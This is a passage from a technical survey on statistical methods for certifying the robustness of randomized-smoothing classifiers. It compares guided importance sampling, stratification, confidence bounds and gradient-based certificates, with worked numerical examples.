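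The gain depends heavily on how the queries are divided among the strata. Suppose t = 2, u is exact, and the strata are y below 1.5, y from 1.5 to 2.5, and y above 2.5. All copies below 1.5 return c_A and all copies above 2.5 fail, so only the middle stratum, which contains 6.1% of the noise, has any uncertainty. The gain is 1.9 if each stratum receives queries in proportion to its probability, and 15 if half of all queries go to the middle stratum.

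The outer strata still need some queries, because the estimator is unbiased only if every stratum is sampled. Those queries also test whether f fails where we would not expect it to based on the direction.

Proportional division never does worse than random sampling, even if the direction is useless. Concentrating the queries can do worse if it leaves too few in a stratum where many of the failures occur. The best division makes n_k proportional to p_k √(q_k(1 − q_k)), where q_k is the failure probability in stratum k. Since q_k is unknown, the user must estimate it from a pilot sample.

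### A half-space as a control variate

The fourth estimator compares f with a half-space classifier whose failure probability is known. Let H(z) be 1 if y exceeds a chosen threshold b, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is Φ(−b), so

q̂ = Φ(−b) + average of (I(z) − H(z))

has mean q for any u and any b. Statisticians call H a control variate. The noise is drawn from the smoothing noise, and every copy takes one query. The difference is zero wherever f and the half-space agree, so random error comes only from copies on which they disagree. The variance per query is the probability of disagreement minus (q − Φ(−b))².

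The threshold b can differ from the distance to the nearest boundary point. In the sphere example, setting b to that distance, 2, gives a gain of only 1.7, while setting it to 1.62, the typical distance found by line sampling, gives a gain of almost 60.

This estimator needs a very accurate direction, however. At t = 3 with a cosine of 0.99, the gain is 2.7. At 0.9, the variance is slightly higher than that of random sampling, because two half-spaces this far from x overlap little. Multiplying both H and Φ(−b) by a well-chosen coefficient prevents this loss. The estimator then has the same variance as proportional stratification with a single cut at b, but the gain at a cosine of 0.9 is only 1.3. The method's main advantage is that it can reuse random queries the user has already made.

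The table compares the gain per query of all four estimators for a flat boundary at t = 3. The values are for ten queries per line, many thin strata with the best division of queries among them, and a control variate with b = t and no coefficient.

| Cosine c | Shifted Gaussian, best length | Line sampling | Stratification | Control variate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 222 | exact | exact in the limit | exact |
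| 0.9 | 36 | 15 | 52 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

When the direction is imprecise, stratification and a short shift work best, with almost equal results. Stratification has the practical advantage of producing plain counts, while the shifted Gaussian produces weights that can be very large. Confidence bounds for weighted samples are a separate problem, and without such a bound, none of these gains reduces the number of samples a certificate needs.

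### Including the cost of finding the direction

At t = 3, random sampling needs about 74,000 queries for a relative error of 10%. This agrees with the rule in *Enhanced sequential directional importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* that a probability near 10⁻ᵏ takes about 10ᵏ⁺² samples. If gradients give the exact normal, the shifted Gaussian needs about 330 queries, plus those used to find a boundary point.

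If f returns only labels, better alignment takes more queries. The table applies the cosine formula of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues to a CIFAR-10 image and uses the best shift for each cosine. It does not count the queries needed to reach the boundary.

| Cosine c | Queries for the normal | Queries for the estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| no direction | 0 | 73,980 | 73,980 |
| 0.5 | 1,610 | 34,460 | 36,070 |
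| 0.7 | 4,630 | 13,230 | 17,860 |
| 0.8 | 8,580 | 6,170 | 14,750 |
| 0.9 | 20,570 | 2,050 | 22,620 |

The best strategy is to stop at a cosine of about 0.8, which reduces the total fivefold. Estimating the normal more accurately takes more computation than it saves.

The result depends strongly on t. At t = 2, random sampling needs only 4,300 queries for the same relative error, and a label-only search reduces the total by at most about 2%. At t = 4, random sampling needs 3.2 million queries, and a cosine of 0.9 reduces the total to about 29,000. For most inputs with a moderate radius, a label-only search is therefore not worth the queries it uses.

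### Failures that lie in another direction

All these calculations assume a single flat boundary. Suppose there is a second flat piece at the same distance, perpendicular to the first, so that q is about 0.0027 at t = 3. Noise shifted towards the first piece reaches the second as rarely as unshifted noise does. The samples that reach it have a median weight of 0.011, although their mean weight is 1. Most runs therefore miss nearly all of the second piece's contribution and return about half the true probability, while a few return far too much.

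The estimator is still unbiased, but a typical result underestimates q and so inflates the radius.

Searches for failures easily create this problem because they tend to converge on a single failure, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) observes. If a search finds the most probable point in each failure region, one can centre a Gaussian on each point and sample from the mixture. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) finds these points, called dominating points, with mixed integer programming, an exact optimization method that uses an integer variable to represent whether each network unit is on or off. After finding one point, it excludes the surrounding region and searches the rest for the next one.

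*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) extends the idea to systems that are not networks of this kind. It trains a network on examples of safe and dangerous cases, finds the dominating points of that network, and then samples the real system around them. For crashes in a simulated driving scenario, this method needed 43 times fewer samples than random sampling to reach a relative error of 10%. For misclassifications by a traffic sign classifier, it needed more than 600 times fewer.

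These are failure probabilities, not certificates. The optimization also needs one integer variable for each unit in the trained network. Its list of dominating points is complete only for that network, so the mixture can miss failures of the real system that the network has not learned.

### Attack-driven importance sampling

*Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) is the closest test of these ideas on image classifiers. Their method uses an adversarial attack to find a region where the network is vulnerable, then concentrates importance sampling there. They compared it with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling, which starts without a direction and repeatedly refits its sampling distribution to the most informative samples so far.

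Tit and Furon report accurate estimates for a variety of models on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that the method depends on an effective attack and cannot handle very high-dimensional data such as ImageNet.

The formulas above suggest that the attack matters so much because one that stops at a distant or unrepresentative boundary point gives a shift that is too long and misaligned, which at t = 3 can easily be worse than no shift. The formulas do not explain the failure on ImageNet, since the dimension cancels when the boundary is flat and the normal is exact. Slight curvature in 150,000 dimensions, or many failure regions of similar importance, could be responsible. Tit's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation*, also emphasizes that traditional reliability methods are difficult to apply to high-dimensional data.

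### Following gradients without a fixed direction

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, move many noisy copies towards failure in stages, using each copy's own gradients instead of one direction for all samples. They define V(z) as the amount by which the score of c_A exceeds the highest other score, or zero if the copy is misclassified. A parameter β controls how strongly the sampling distribution favours small V. The distribution is the original noise at β = 0 and contains only failures at infinite β.

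1. Draw N noisy copies from the original noise.
2. Choose the next β so that the weights exp(−(increase in β) × V) are not too uneven.
3. Average these weights over the copies and multiply the running estimate by the result.
4. Discard copies at random, mostly those with a large V, and replace them with duplicates of the survivors.
5. Move every copy T times with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to propose long moves and accepts or rejects them so as to preserve the current distribution.
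6. Repeat from step 2 until enough copies fail, then multiply the estimate by the fraction that do.

In each stage, the average weight estimates the ratio of the normalizing constants of two successive distributions. The constant is 1 for β = 0 and q for infinite β, so the product of the ratios is q. Duplicating survivors preserves the expected value of the estimate, and the moves in step 5 preserve the distribution, so by induction over the stages the estimate is unbiased. The proof treats the values of β as fixed, but the algorithm chooses them using the same copies, which can introduce a small bias.

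Tit and colleagues compared this method with versions that propose moves at random, including the earlier method of Webb and colleagues. They counted each gradient computation as two queries. On a linear model with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the gradient methods did better with few queries, but this advantage disappeared with many queries. At 10⁻¹², the gradient methods were clearly better for all numbers of queries.

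A linear model is also the ideal case for a fixed direction. Sampling from a Gaussian shifted to the boundary along the exact normal reaches a relative error of 10% in about 540 queries for a probability of 10⁻⁶ and 810 for 10⁻¹². The staged methods used tens of thousands of queries, so their advantage has to come from boundaries that no single direction describes well.

On MNIST, Tit and colleagues used a small network with 784 inputs and added uniform noise to a correctly classified image. At one noise level, the reference probability was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. The gradient method came close to this value with T = 10 moves per stage. The method of Webb and colleagues needed at least 500, and its results varied much more. With fewer moves, its estimates were far too low. The reference value came from a long run of the gradient method, but all methods approached it when given more computation.

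They also tested one ImageNet image on each of two networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet18, with reference failure probabilities of 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. For ResNet18, the method of Webb and colleagues gave an estimate of zero even at its largest settings. The gradient methods gave more consistent estimates for both networks. A simpler variant that takes one gradient step per move did about as well as full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and slightly better on MNIST.

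These probabilities are much smaller than those that matter for most certificates. A probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a radius of about 5.6σ, well beyond the usual ceiling of 3.81σ. Tit and colleagues state that their guarantees are only asymptotic, meaning they apply as the number of copies grows without limit. Tit, Furon and Rousset derived guarantees for finite samples in an earlier paper, *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (2021). That method uses staged sampling without gradients to test whether a failure probability is below a critical level.

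More recent work replaces most queries to the system with a surrogate, an approximation that takes little computation to evaluate. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between known values, to locate the failure boundary and build a sampling distribution. It criticizes an earlier method of this type for lacking a guarantee, because the method's samples need not become dense and may leave parts of the space unexplored. Densely covering a 3,072-dimensional space is infeasible, so the approach seems better suited to engineering problems with few variables.

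### Antithetic and quasi-random noise

Two standard techniques reduce variance without knowledge of the boundary. Antithetic sampling queries f at both x + ε and x − ε. Quasi-random sampling replaces independent draws with more evenly spread points. Neither seems to have been used to estimate p_A in randomized smoothing. Cullen and colleagues define the standard estimator with independent draws, which the Clopper-Pearson bound requires.

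Antithetic pairs would help little. For a flat boundary, ε and −ε can never both cross it, so the gain is (1 − q)/(1 − 2q), which is 1.8 at t = 0.5 but only 1.02 at t = 2. If f instead fails symmetrically on both sides of x, the second query of each pair adds no information, so the gain is one half.

Quasi-random points work best when a few coordinates determine the result. In smoothing, the important coordinate is the component along the boundary normal, so one would first have to rotate the noise to align a coordinate with that normal. Spreading that coordinate evenly is then almost the same as proportional stratification.

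Other work uses more structured noise. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies against perturbations measured by the sum of absolute changes, using noise whose components need not be independent. This allows a deterministic certificate with no sampling error, but it certifies a different smoothed classifier and does not reduce the computation needed to estimate the Gaussian p_A. *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (2024) applies quantum amplitude estimation to smoothing with discrete noise. This method is quadratically faster than Monte Carlo but requires running the classifier on a quantum computer.

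## Turning boundary-guided samples into a valid certificate

Cohen and colleagues did not use Webb and colleagues' faster estimator because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees. The same concern applies to every estimator that samples along a chosen direction. A certificate needs an upper bound on the failure probability q that is too low in at most a fraction α of runs, for any base classifier f, and low variance does not provide such a bound.

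The Clopper-Pearson bound does not give a valid certificate here, because it requires a count of independent yes-or-no trials under the smoothing noise. If the noise comes from a Gaussian shifted to a flat boundary, about half the copies fail whatever q is, so the raw count cannot be used to estimate q. The weighted terms w(z) I(z) have mean q, but they are not yes-or-no values, and they have no upper limit because the weight exp(−sy + s²/2) grows without bound as y, the noise component along the chosen direction, becomes more negative. No large weight enters the average if all failures lie beyond the piece of boundary that the guide found, but a certificate cannot assume this about f.

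### How a missed piece stays invisible

Suppose the decision boundary has two flat pieces on opposite sides of x, at distances 3σ and 2.5σ, and a search has found only the farther one. The true failure probability is 0.00135 + 0.00621 = 0.0076, which justifies a radius of 2.43σ.

The sampler now draws 10,000 noisy copies from a Gaussian shifted by 3σ towards the piece the search found. A copy crosses the other piece with probability Φ(−5.5), about two in a hundred million, so only one run in about 5,000 contains such a copy. In the other runs, the estimate of q is close to 0.00135, with an apparent relative error of 1.8%. Adding 3.09 standard errors, as one would for a Gaussian estimate at α = 0.001, gives an upper bound of 0.00143 and a radius of 2.98σ. This certificate is false, because a perturbation slightly longer than 2.5σ towards the missed piece changes g's prediction.

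The true variance per query is about 5,600, roughly 900 million times the sample variance. Almost all of it comes from copies that never appear in the run. If one did appear, its weight would be at least e¹², or about 163,000, and the estimated failure probability would jump above 16. Drawing more shifted samples would not help in practice, because the apparent error would shrink long before the first such copy appeared.

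### How many pieces there can be

One remedy is to find every piece. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* did this for classifiers that take ten numbers describing a telescope image. Around one test input, the exact search found 53 dominating points for a random forest of ten trees and 217 for a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 units.

A complete list of dominating points limits the weights. If the sampling distribution is an equal mixture of r Gaussians, one centred on each dominating point, and the nearest point lies at distance t, no failure can have a weight above r e^(−t²/2). With r = 217, this limit is 2.4 at t = 3 and 0.07 at t = 4. The limit is proven for f, so a confidence bound may rely on it. Completing the list is difficult, however. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and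 Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, ran the search on an equally small network for handwritten digits, with 784 inputs. After a week it had found 100 points, and they stopped it before it finished.

Bai and colleagues also argue that a complete list is often unnecessary. Conventionally, a sampling scheme must include every dominating point, because omitting one can make the variance enormous, as in the example above. But the extra variance comes from events so improbable that a run of ordinary size almost never contains one. If the omitted pieces contribute little to q, a typical estimate is accurate despite the variance. They therefore judge an estimator by how close it comes to the truth with high probability at a moderate sample size. They prove that, by this standard, using only the nearest dominating points is enough as failures become rarer.

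Results on their digit classifier support the argument. Estimates using between one and 41 dominating points were nearly the same, and they agreed with plain Monte Carlo wherever that was feasible. Adding points tended to widen the confidence intervals. The half-space beyond the nearest point contained about 80% of the failure probability. The shifted copies also sampled the other 20%, since almost 1% of them failed outside that half-space. In this network, the other pieces of the failure region apparently lay close enough to the first for the same shift to reach them.

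However, the estimate was about half as large when Bai and colleagues deliberately left out an equally important part of the failure region on the opposite side. They tested a ten-step random walk that fails if it strays too far in either direction. With 10,000 samples shifted towards one side, they estimated a failure probability of 3.18 × 10⁻⁴, with a 95% interval of ±0.18 × 10⁻⁴. Sampling towards all the dominating points gave 6.15 × 10⁻⁴. They regard such an underestimate as useful because it has the right order of magnitude.

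This is not good enough for a certificate. Halving q at 3σ adds about 0.2σ to the radius, far more than the sampling error that the guide was meant to remove. Bai and colleagues construct confidence intervals for samples that omit the less important points, but these are valid only as the failure probability approaches zero, and only if the sample size does not grow too fast. In one test with a failure probability of 0.0089, their narrower interval contained the true value in about 92% of runs instead of 95%. They recommend their criterion as a complement to the traditional ones, which they consider safer when all the points can be found.

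### Capping the weights

Statisticians call the half-and-half mixture of smoothing noise and shifted noise a defensive mixture. Its weights stay below 2 even if the guide is wrong, so it can support a certificate without a complete list. The procedure has five steps.

1. Use separate queries or gradients to choose a direction u and a shift length s, then fix both.
2. For each of n new copies, toss a fair coin. Draw the noise from the smoothing distribution after heads and from the shifted Gaussian after tails.
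3. Query f and compute the weight from the density of the whole mixture, w = 2/(1 + exp(sy − s²/2)).
4. Record Z = w if f returns a class other than c_A, and Z = 0 otherwise.
5. Compute an upper confidence bound on the mean of Z, which is q, and put 1 minus that bound into the radius formula as the lower bound on p_A.

In the example with the missed piece, about 31 of 10,000 copies would cross that piece, each with a weight of almost 2. The estimate would then be close to the correct value, 0.0076.

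The first step uses separate queries for the same reason that CERTIFY uses two samples. If the direction were chosen after seeing the final answers, it could be one that happens to make q look small, and the terms Z would no longer have mean q.

What remains is a confidence bound for independent values between 0 and a known maximum W. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one for weighted samples. They divide each Z by W so that it lies between 0 and 1, apply an existing bound by Maurer and Pontil, and multiply the result by W. With probability at least 1 − α,

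q ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/α)/n) + 7W ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where Z̄ is the average of the observed values and V their sample variance. This is an empirical Bernstein bound. The middle term rewards a good guide, because V is then small. The last term does not depend on the data at all. It allows for failures with the maximum weight that are too rare to have appeared in the sample, which is exactly the danger that the observed variance conceals.

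### A bound from betting

The betting argument behind Voráček's confidence sequence also works for values that are not yes or no. Voráček credits Orabona and Jun with the version for bounded variables in general. To test whether q could be as large as some candidate m, the gambler now bets that the values will average less than m. Each query multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(m − Z),

where λ sets the size of the bet and must not exceed 1/(W − m), so that the wealth can never become negative. The expected factor is again 1 if m is the true mean, so the upper bound on q is the smallest m at which the wealth has reached 1/α.

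With W = 2 and λ = 1/2, and as long as the observed values are small, the bound is approximately

Z̄ + 2 ln(1/α)/n + V/4.

For α = 0.001, the part that does not depend on the data is 13.8/n, compared with 35.5/n in the Bernstein bound.

The table applies both bounds to a flat boundary at 3σ, where q = Φ(−3) = 0.00135. The guide has the exact normal, the shift has length 3, and α is 0.001. Each entry is the upper bound on q in a typical run, followed by the certified radius.

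| Queries n | Random, Clopper-Pearson | Mixture, Bernstein | Mixture, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0029 (2.76σ) | 0.0050 (2.57σ) | 0.0027 (2.78σ) |
| 100,000 | 0.00175 (2.92σ) | 0.00175 (2.92σ) | 0.00149 (2.97σ) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00147 (2.97σ) | 0.00140 (2.99σ) | 0.00137 (3.00σ) |

With the Bernstein bound, the guided certificate is clearly worse than the ordinary one at 10,000 queries, matches it at 100,000, and is better only at a million. The betting bound is slightly better than Clopper-Pearson from 10,000 queries onward.

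These improvements are much smaller than the mixture's variance gain of 96. Random sampling needs about 12,000 queries to match the betting bound from 10,000 guided queries, 700,000 to match 100,000, and 43 million to match one million. For small samples, nearly all of the bound's width comes from the allowance for unseen failures, which a better guide cannot reduce.

Setting λ to 1/2 is risky because it is nearly the largest bet allowed, so one failure with a weight close to 2 wipes out almost all the money. In the example where the guide misses the nearer piece, this bet still gives a valid bound, but the bound is 0.029, which reduces the radius to 1.9σ. A bet of 1/4 gives 0.013 and 2.24σ. The user can hedge by placing half of the starting money on each bet. The better bet must then multiply its money by at most 2,000 instead of 1,000. With the hedge, the bound is still about 0.0029 when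 the guide is right, about the same as random sampling gives, and 0.013 when the guide misses the nearer piece.

Betting is also more flexible than the Bernstein bound, which in the form above requires a fixed n and a fixed sampling distribution. Betting only requires each new Z to have mean q given everything seen so far. The user may therefore adjust the direction, the shift and λ between queries, as long as each choice precedes the query it affects. Every certification query can then also improve the guide, and the user may stop at any time.

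### How much of the sample to guide

The best share of copies to draw from the shifted Gaussian depends on the number of queries. If the share is 10% instead of half, no weight exceeds 1.11, and the allowance for unseen failures is almost as small as in random sampling. The gain in variance falls from 96 to 18, but the betting bound at 10,000 queries improves from 0.0027 to 0.0022, which certifies 2.86σ. Random sampling would need about 30,000 queries to certify the same radius. The 10% share is still slightly better at 100,000 queries, but the equal mixture is better at a million.

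Dietrich and colleagues, working in control engineering, also guided a small share of the samples in their larger experiment. They studied how often a system violates its specification when it starts from a random state in a region that is safe according to a simplified model. They learned the failure region with a Gaussian process and sampled more densely there. In a simulation of a quadrotor with 12 state variables, they guided 15% of one million samples and allowed an error probability of 10⁻⁶. The weighted bound on the failure probability was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for the binomial bound from plain sampling. A reference run of 100 million samples gave 0.0137.

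Even a perfect guide with a 15% share would typically give 0.0139 under their formula, so the reported run seems to have been slightly lucky. If these were failure probabilities of an image classifier, the difference between the two bounds would change the radius by about 0.01σ. The million simulations don't include those needed to learn the failure region.

The other test, a car braking behind another car, had a failure probability of 0.00845. The gap between the weighted bound and the true value shrank roughly as 1/n, while the binomial gap shrank as 1/√n. The faster rate cannot last indefinitely, because a fixed share of unguided samples keeps the variance above zero and the square-root term eventually dominates. For the equal mixture at 3σ, that happens at about six million queries, so the faster rate holds for most practical sample sizes.

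Dietrich and colleagues proved their guarantee for failure probabilities in control, not for smoothed classifiers. Extending it to them requires no new theory, because Cohen and colleagues' radius theorem holds for any valid lower bound on p_A, however it is obtained.

### The ceiling remains

Without further knowledge of f, guided sampling cannot get past the 3.81σ ceiling for 100,000 queries, even though it is most efficient when failures are rare. For any sampling distribution, the noise vectors that it produces least often relative to the smoothing noise can be collected into a region with smoothing probability p that each query hits with probability at most p. A classifier that fails only in this region passes all n queries with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is below 1 − α^(1/n), that probability exceeds α, so a rule that always reported an upper bound below p on the failure probability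 after n agreeing answers would be wrong with probability above α.

The defensive mixture lowers the ceiling slightly. Only half of its copies search without a preferred direction, so at 100,000 queries the betting bound cannot certify more than 3.64σ, even if q is almost zero. A guide therefore helps only when q is large enough for the sample to contain failures. Certifying more than the ceiling allows requires a fact about f that sampling cannot provide, such as a complete list of dominating points.

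### Counting unexpected failures

The control variate and stratification avoid large weights altogether. If the half-space y > b serves as a prediction of where f fails, the failure probability splits into

q = Φ(−b) + P(f fails, y ≤ b) − P(f returns c_A, y > b).

The first term is known exactly. The second is the probability of an unexpected failure, meaning one the half-space does not predict. The third can only reduce q, so Φ(−b) plus an upper bound on the second term is an upper bound on q. An unexpected failure is a yes-or-no event under the smoothing noise, so the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound applies to its probability, with the full error level α.

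This is the simplest certified form of the control variate. It works with the queries that CERTIFY already draws, provided the user fixes u and b before seeing the answers. With the exact normal and b = 3, the flat example has no unexpected failures, so the bound is 0.00135 + 6.9/n, or 0.0020 at 10,000 queries and 0.00142 at 100,000. The corresponding radii are 2.87σ and 2.98σ, larger than those from either bound for the equal mixture.

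If the guide misses a piece of the boundary, failures there count as unexpected and appear at their natural rate, so the bound remains valid. However, the radius can't exceed bσ because the bound always includes Φ(−b). On a curved boundary, line searches using separate queries can find a suitable b.

When the cosine between u and the true normal is only 0.9, many failures fall below any useful threshold. At 100,000 queries, no choice of b then improves noticeably on the 0.00175 from ordinary counting, while a defensive mixture with a shift of 2.4 still gives about 0.0015. Counting with a threshold is therefore better when the boundary is nearly flat and gradients give its normal, and the mixture is better when the direction is only roughly right.

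Stratification extends the same idea to several intervals of y. The user counts failures in each stratum, computes a Clopper-Pearson upper bound U_k for each, and adds up p_k U_k, where p_k is the known probability of the stratum. With K strata, each bound must hold at error level α/K. A stratum far beyond the boundary needs no queries, since setting its U_k to 1 adds only its small p_k. The sum is somewhat conservative because it puts every stratum at its upper limit at once, so a few strata are better than many.

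In line sampling, each line contributes a probability between 0 and 1, so the Bernstein and betting bounds also apply, with W = 1. Neither bound can correct for a stretch of failures that the line search misses.

### A finite-sample guarantee for splitting

Methods that move copies towards failure in stages, like Webb and colleagues' estimator, have no fixed direction and no simple weights to cap. The 2021 test by Tit and colleagues also works in stages but has finite-sample guarantees, and they report that it needs few calls to the network even for large models.

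A splitting method that replaces one copy at a time shows how such a test can work.

1. Draw N copies from the smoothing noise and compute for each the score S, which is negative while f returns c_A and positive after a failure.
2. Remove the copy with the lowest score. Replace it with a new draw from the smoothing noise, restricted to scores above the one just removed.
3. Repeat until all N copies fail, and count the replacements.

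If every replacement is an independent draw from the restricted noise, the number of replacements follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/q). Rare failures require many replacements, so a high count is evidence that q is small. For N = 2 and α = 0.001, the test can certify 3σ after 27 replacements and 4σ after 37. With 40 moves per replacement, that takes about 1,100 queries for 3σ and 1,500 for 4σ, compared with at least 5,100 and 218,000 for random sampling.

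Savings this far above the ceiling depend on the assumption that replacements are drawn independently from the restricted noise. Such draws can reach every region with a high enough score, including small pockets far from the current copies. Practical methods instead move a surviving copy step by step, so they can miss a failure region entirely, as in Kanjilal and Bect's two-region problem.

The same error could produce a false certificate in this test, because copies stuck in a region where scores rise slowly need many replacements, which would be mistaken for robustness. A guarantee for finite N covers this error only if it also limits how far the moves fall short of independent draws. For a neural network with thousands of inputs, proving such a limit is probably about as hard as finding all the failure regions. The defensive mixture and the count of unexpected failures don't need this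 limit, because their unguided copies sample every region at a known rate.

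## Spending extra samples to certify a larger radius

All the methods so far improve the estimate of p_A. Even with an exact p_A, the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) would be smaller than the true one, because it is the radius for the worst classifier with that p_A, which has a flat boundary. Further measurements can show that f is not this classifier, which allows a larger certified radius.

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko et al., 2020) describes the general approach, which is to measure several properties of f around x, consider every classifier that shares them, and certify the perturbations under which all of these classifiers keep c_A. Each exact measurement rules out some classifiers, so the certified region can only grow. With finitely many queries, the measurements must share the queries and the error level α, so the region can also shrink.

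### The gradient of the smoothed probability

Let p(x) be the probability that f returns c_A under smoothing noise centred on x. Mohapatra and colleagues use both the value of p and its gradient, which gives the direction and rate of p's fastest increase. For a given value p_A, the gradient has length at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ. Only a flat boundary gives this maximum, so a shorter gradient means that the boundary is not flat.

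The worst remaining classifier returns c_A between two parallel planes and another class outside them. Let the planes lie at distances aσ and bσ on opposite sides of x, with a the smaller, and let m be σ times the length of the gradient. The radius is R = σr, where

Φ(a) + Φ(b) − 1 = p_A,

φ(a) − φ(b) = m,

Φ(a − r) + Φ(b + r) − 1 = 1/2.

The first two equations place the planes so that they match the measurements. The third gives the shift towards the nearer plane at which the probability of c_A falls to one half. If the second plane is infinitely far away, the equations reduce to the standard radius.

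The table shows the radius when p_A and the gradient are known exactly.

| p_A | Standard radius | Gradient half its maximum | Gradient zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25σ | 0.39σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.80 | 0.84σ | 1.01σ | 1.27σ |
| 0.90 | 1.28σ | 1.43σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.43σ | 2.58σ |

The gradient helps most when p_A is low. In Cohen and colleagues' one-dimensional example, f fails only in an interval around x, so the gradient is zero by symmetry. Using this gradient information raises the certified radius from 0.1 to about 0.44, although no perturbation changes the prediction of g.

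Higher derivatives could close such gaps. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that, under Gaussian noise, all the derivatives of p at x determine p everywhere. Knowing them all would give the exact region in which c_A keeps more than half the probability, but no finite sample can provide them all.

A large gradient also helps certify perturbations that do not point straight at the boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance of 2σ, and its normal is spread evenly over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. The standard certificate allows any single pixel value to change by up to 2σ. One value would actually have to change by 111σ to cross the boundary, and knowing p_A and the gradient exactly would be enough to certify any smaller change to that value.

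### Why the gradient is hard to estimate

The gradient can be estimated from class labels alone, because

∇p(x) = E[ε · 1{f(x + ε) = c_A}]/σ².

One averages the noise vectors of the copies that f assigns to c_A. Mohapatra and colleagues subtract one half from the indicator, which leaves the expected average unchanged because the noise has mean zero.

Each coordinate of this average has a small random error, and these errors add up over thousands of coordinates. With d = 3,072 and 100,000 queries, the combined error typically has length 0.088/σ, while the true gradient at p_A = 0.977 has length at most 0.054/σ. Averaging only the copies that fail would reduce the error to 0.027/σ, which is small enough to find a rough direction but not to prove a bound on every coordinate. According to Mohapatra and colleagues, estimating the whole vector with high confidence would take 10 billion queries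 for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet.

The L2 radius depends only on the gradient's length. The squared length can be estimated by splitting the queries into two halves, estimating the gradient from each, and taking the inner product of the two estimates. The errors in the halves are independent, so they cancel on average and leave a random error of about 0.0002 with 200,000 queries (all figures are in units of 1/σ²). Squaring the length of a single estimate from all the queries is too inaccurate, because the random errors add up to 0.0038 on average, while the true squared length is at most 0.0029.

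This random error grows with √d/n instead of d/n. The experiments used 200,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image, which by this rule gives similar precision on both.

Mohapatra and colleagues report only marginal gains in the L2 radius. They report larger gains for perturbations restricted to the red channel and for the L1 radius, which limits the sum of absolute changes. Methods that smooth with uniform noise still did better on L1, though they do poorly on L2. For someone who needs only an L2 certificate, doubling the usual number of queries to measure the gradient seems wasteful.

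### Gradient certificates for regression

The gradient appears more useful when the output is a number. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, define the smoothed prediction as the average output of f under Gaussian noise. They certify a radius within which this average changes by at most a tolerance τ. If V is the variance of the output under the noise, the variance alone gives

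R = σ √(ln(1 + τ²/V)).

If the gradient of the smoothed prediction has length G, the largest possible change at distance R becomes

√(V − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R G.

The last term is the linear change in the output, and the first term bounds the rest of the change. For small R, the first term grows only as R², so a small gradient can increase the radius considerably. If τ is a tenth of the output's standard deviation, the variance alone gives a radius of 0.10σ, and a gradient of zero raises it to 0.37σ.

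On a task of predicting the rotation angle of handwritten digits, Zhang and Frank used 10,000 samples per input and a tolerance of 10 degrees. Their best certificate, which uses the gradient, the mean and the known range of outputs, had an average radius of 0.210. Without the gradient, the average was 0.090. An earlier method reached 0.120. Each method used its own best σ. The 0.210 and 0.090 averages are at 90% confidence, far below the 99.9% usual in classification. For the earlier method, 90% is the target probability that the output stays within the tolerance.

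For a second task, estimating age from a photograph, they used 5,000 samples per input and again reported larger radii with the gradient. A diagnostic run on one photograph raises doubts about these estimates. At σ = 0.06, the output variance V was 0.971 and the estimated squared gradient length G² was 769, but the inequality σ²G² ≤ V, which they prove, limits G² to at most 270. The estimate is probably too large because their estimator multiplies the noise by the predicted age, about 28, instead of by its deviation from the mean, about one year. The reference radius from this run, 0.1088, is exactly what the variance alone gives for a tolerance of five years, so the gradient contributed nothing.

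The certificates also lack a finite-sample guarantee, because Zhang and Frank rely on confidence intervals that become accurate only as the sample grows. In the rotation task, they use the estimated mean without any interval. They tested the rotation certificates on 100 images at σ = 0.5 and 95% confidence, with an attack that used about 1.05 million evaluations per image. For 18 images, the attack reached its search limit without exceeding the tolerance. For the other 82, the radius it found averaged 3.4 times the certified one.

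For two images, however, the certified radius was 2.6 and 1.5 times the radius at which the attack succeeded. Zhang and Frank attribute this to finite-sample error in the variance and gradient, and note that two failures in 100 are within the permitted 5%. That is weak reassurance, because an attack finds only some of the false certificates, and a radius 2.6 times too large is a serious error. Part of the discrepancy may also arise because the attack averaged the predicted angles around the circle, while the certificate averaged them as ordinary numbers. The two averages can differ when predictions fall near 180 degrees.

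### A second noise distribution

Another way to exclude the flat boundary is to query f under a second noise distribution. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the smoothing noise that defines g and uses the second distribution only to learn more about f. It estimates the probability of c_A separately from each sample, rather than combining the samples with importance weights, and a possible f has to match both estimates.

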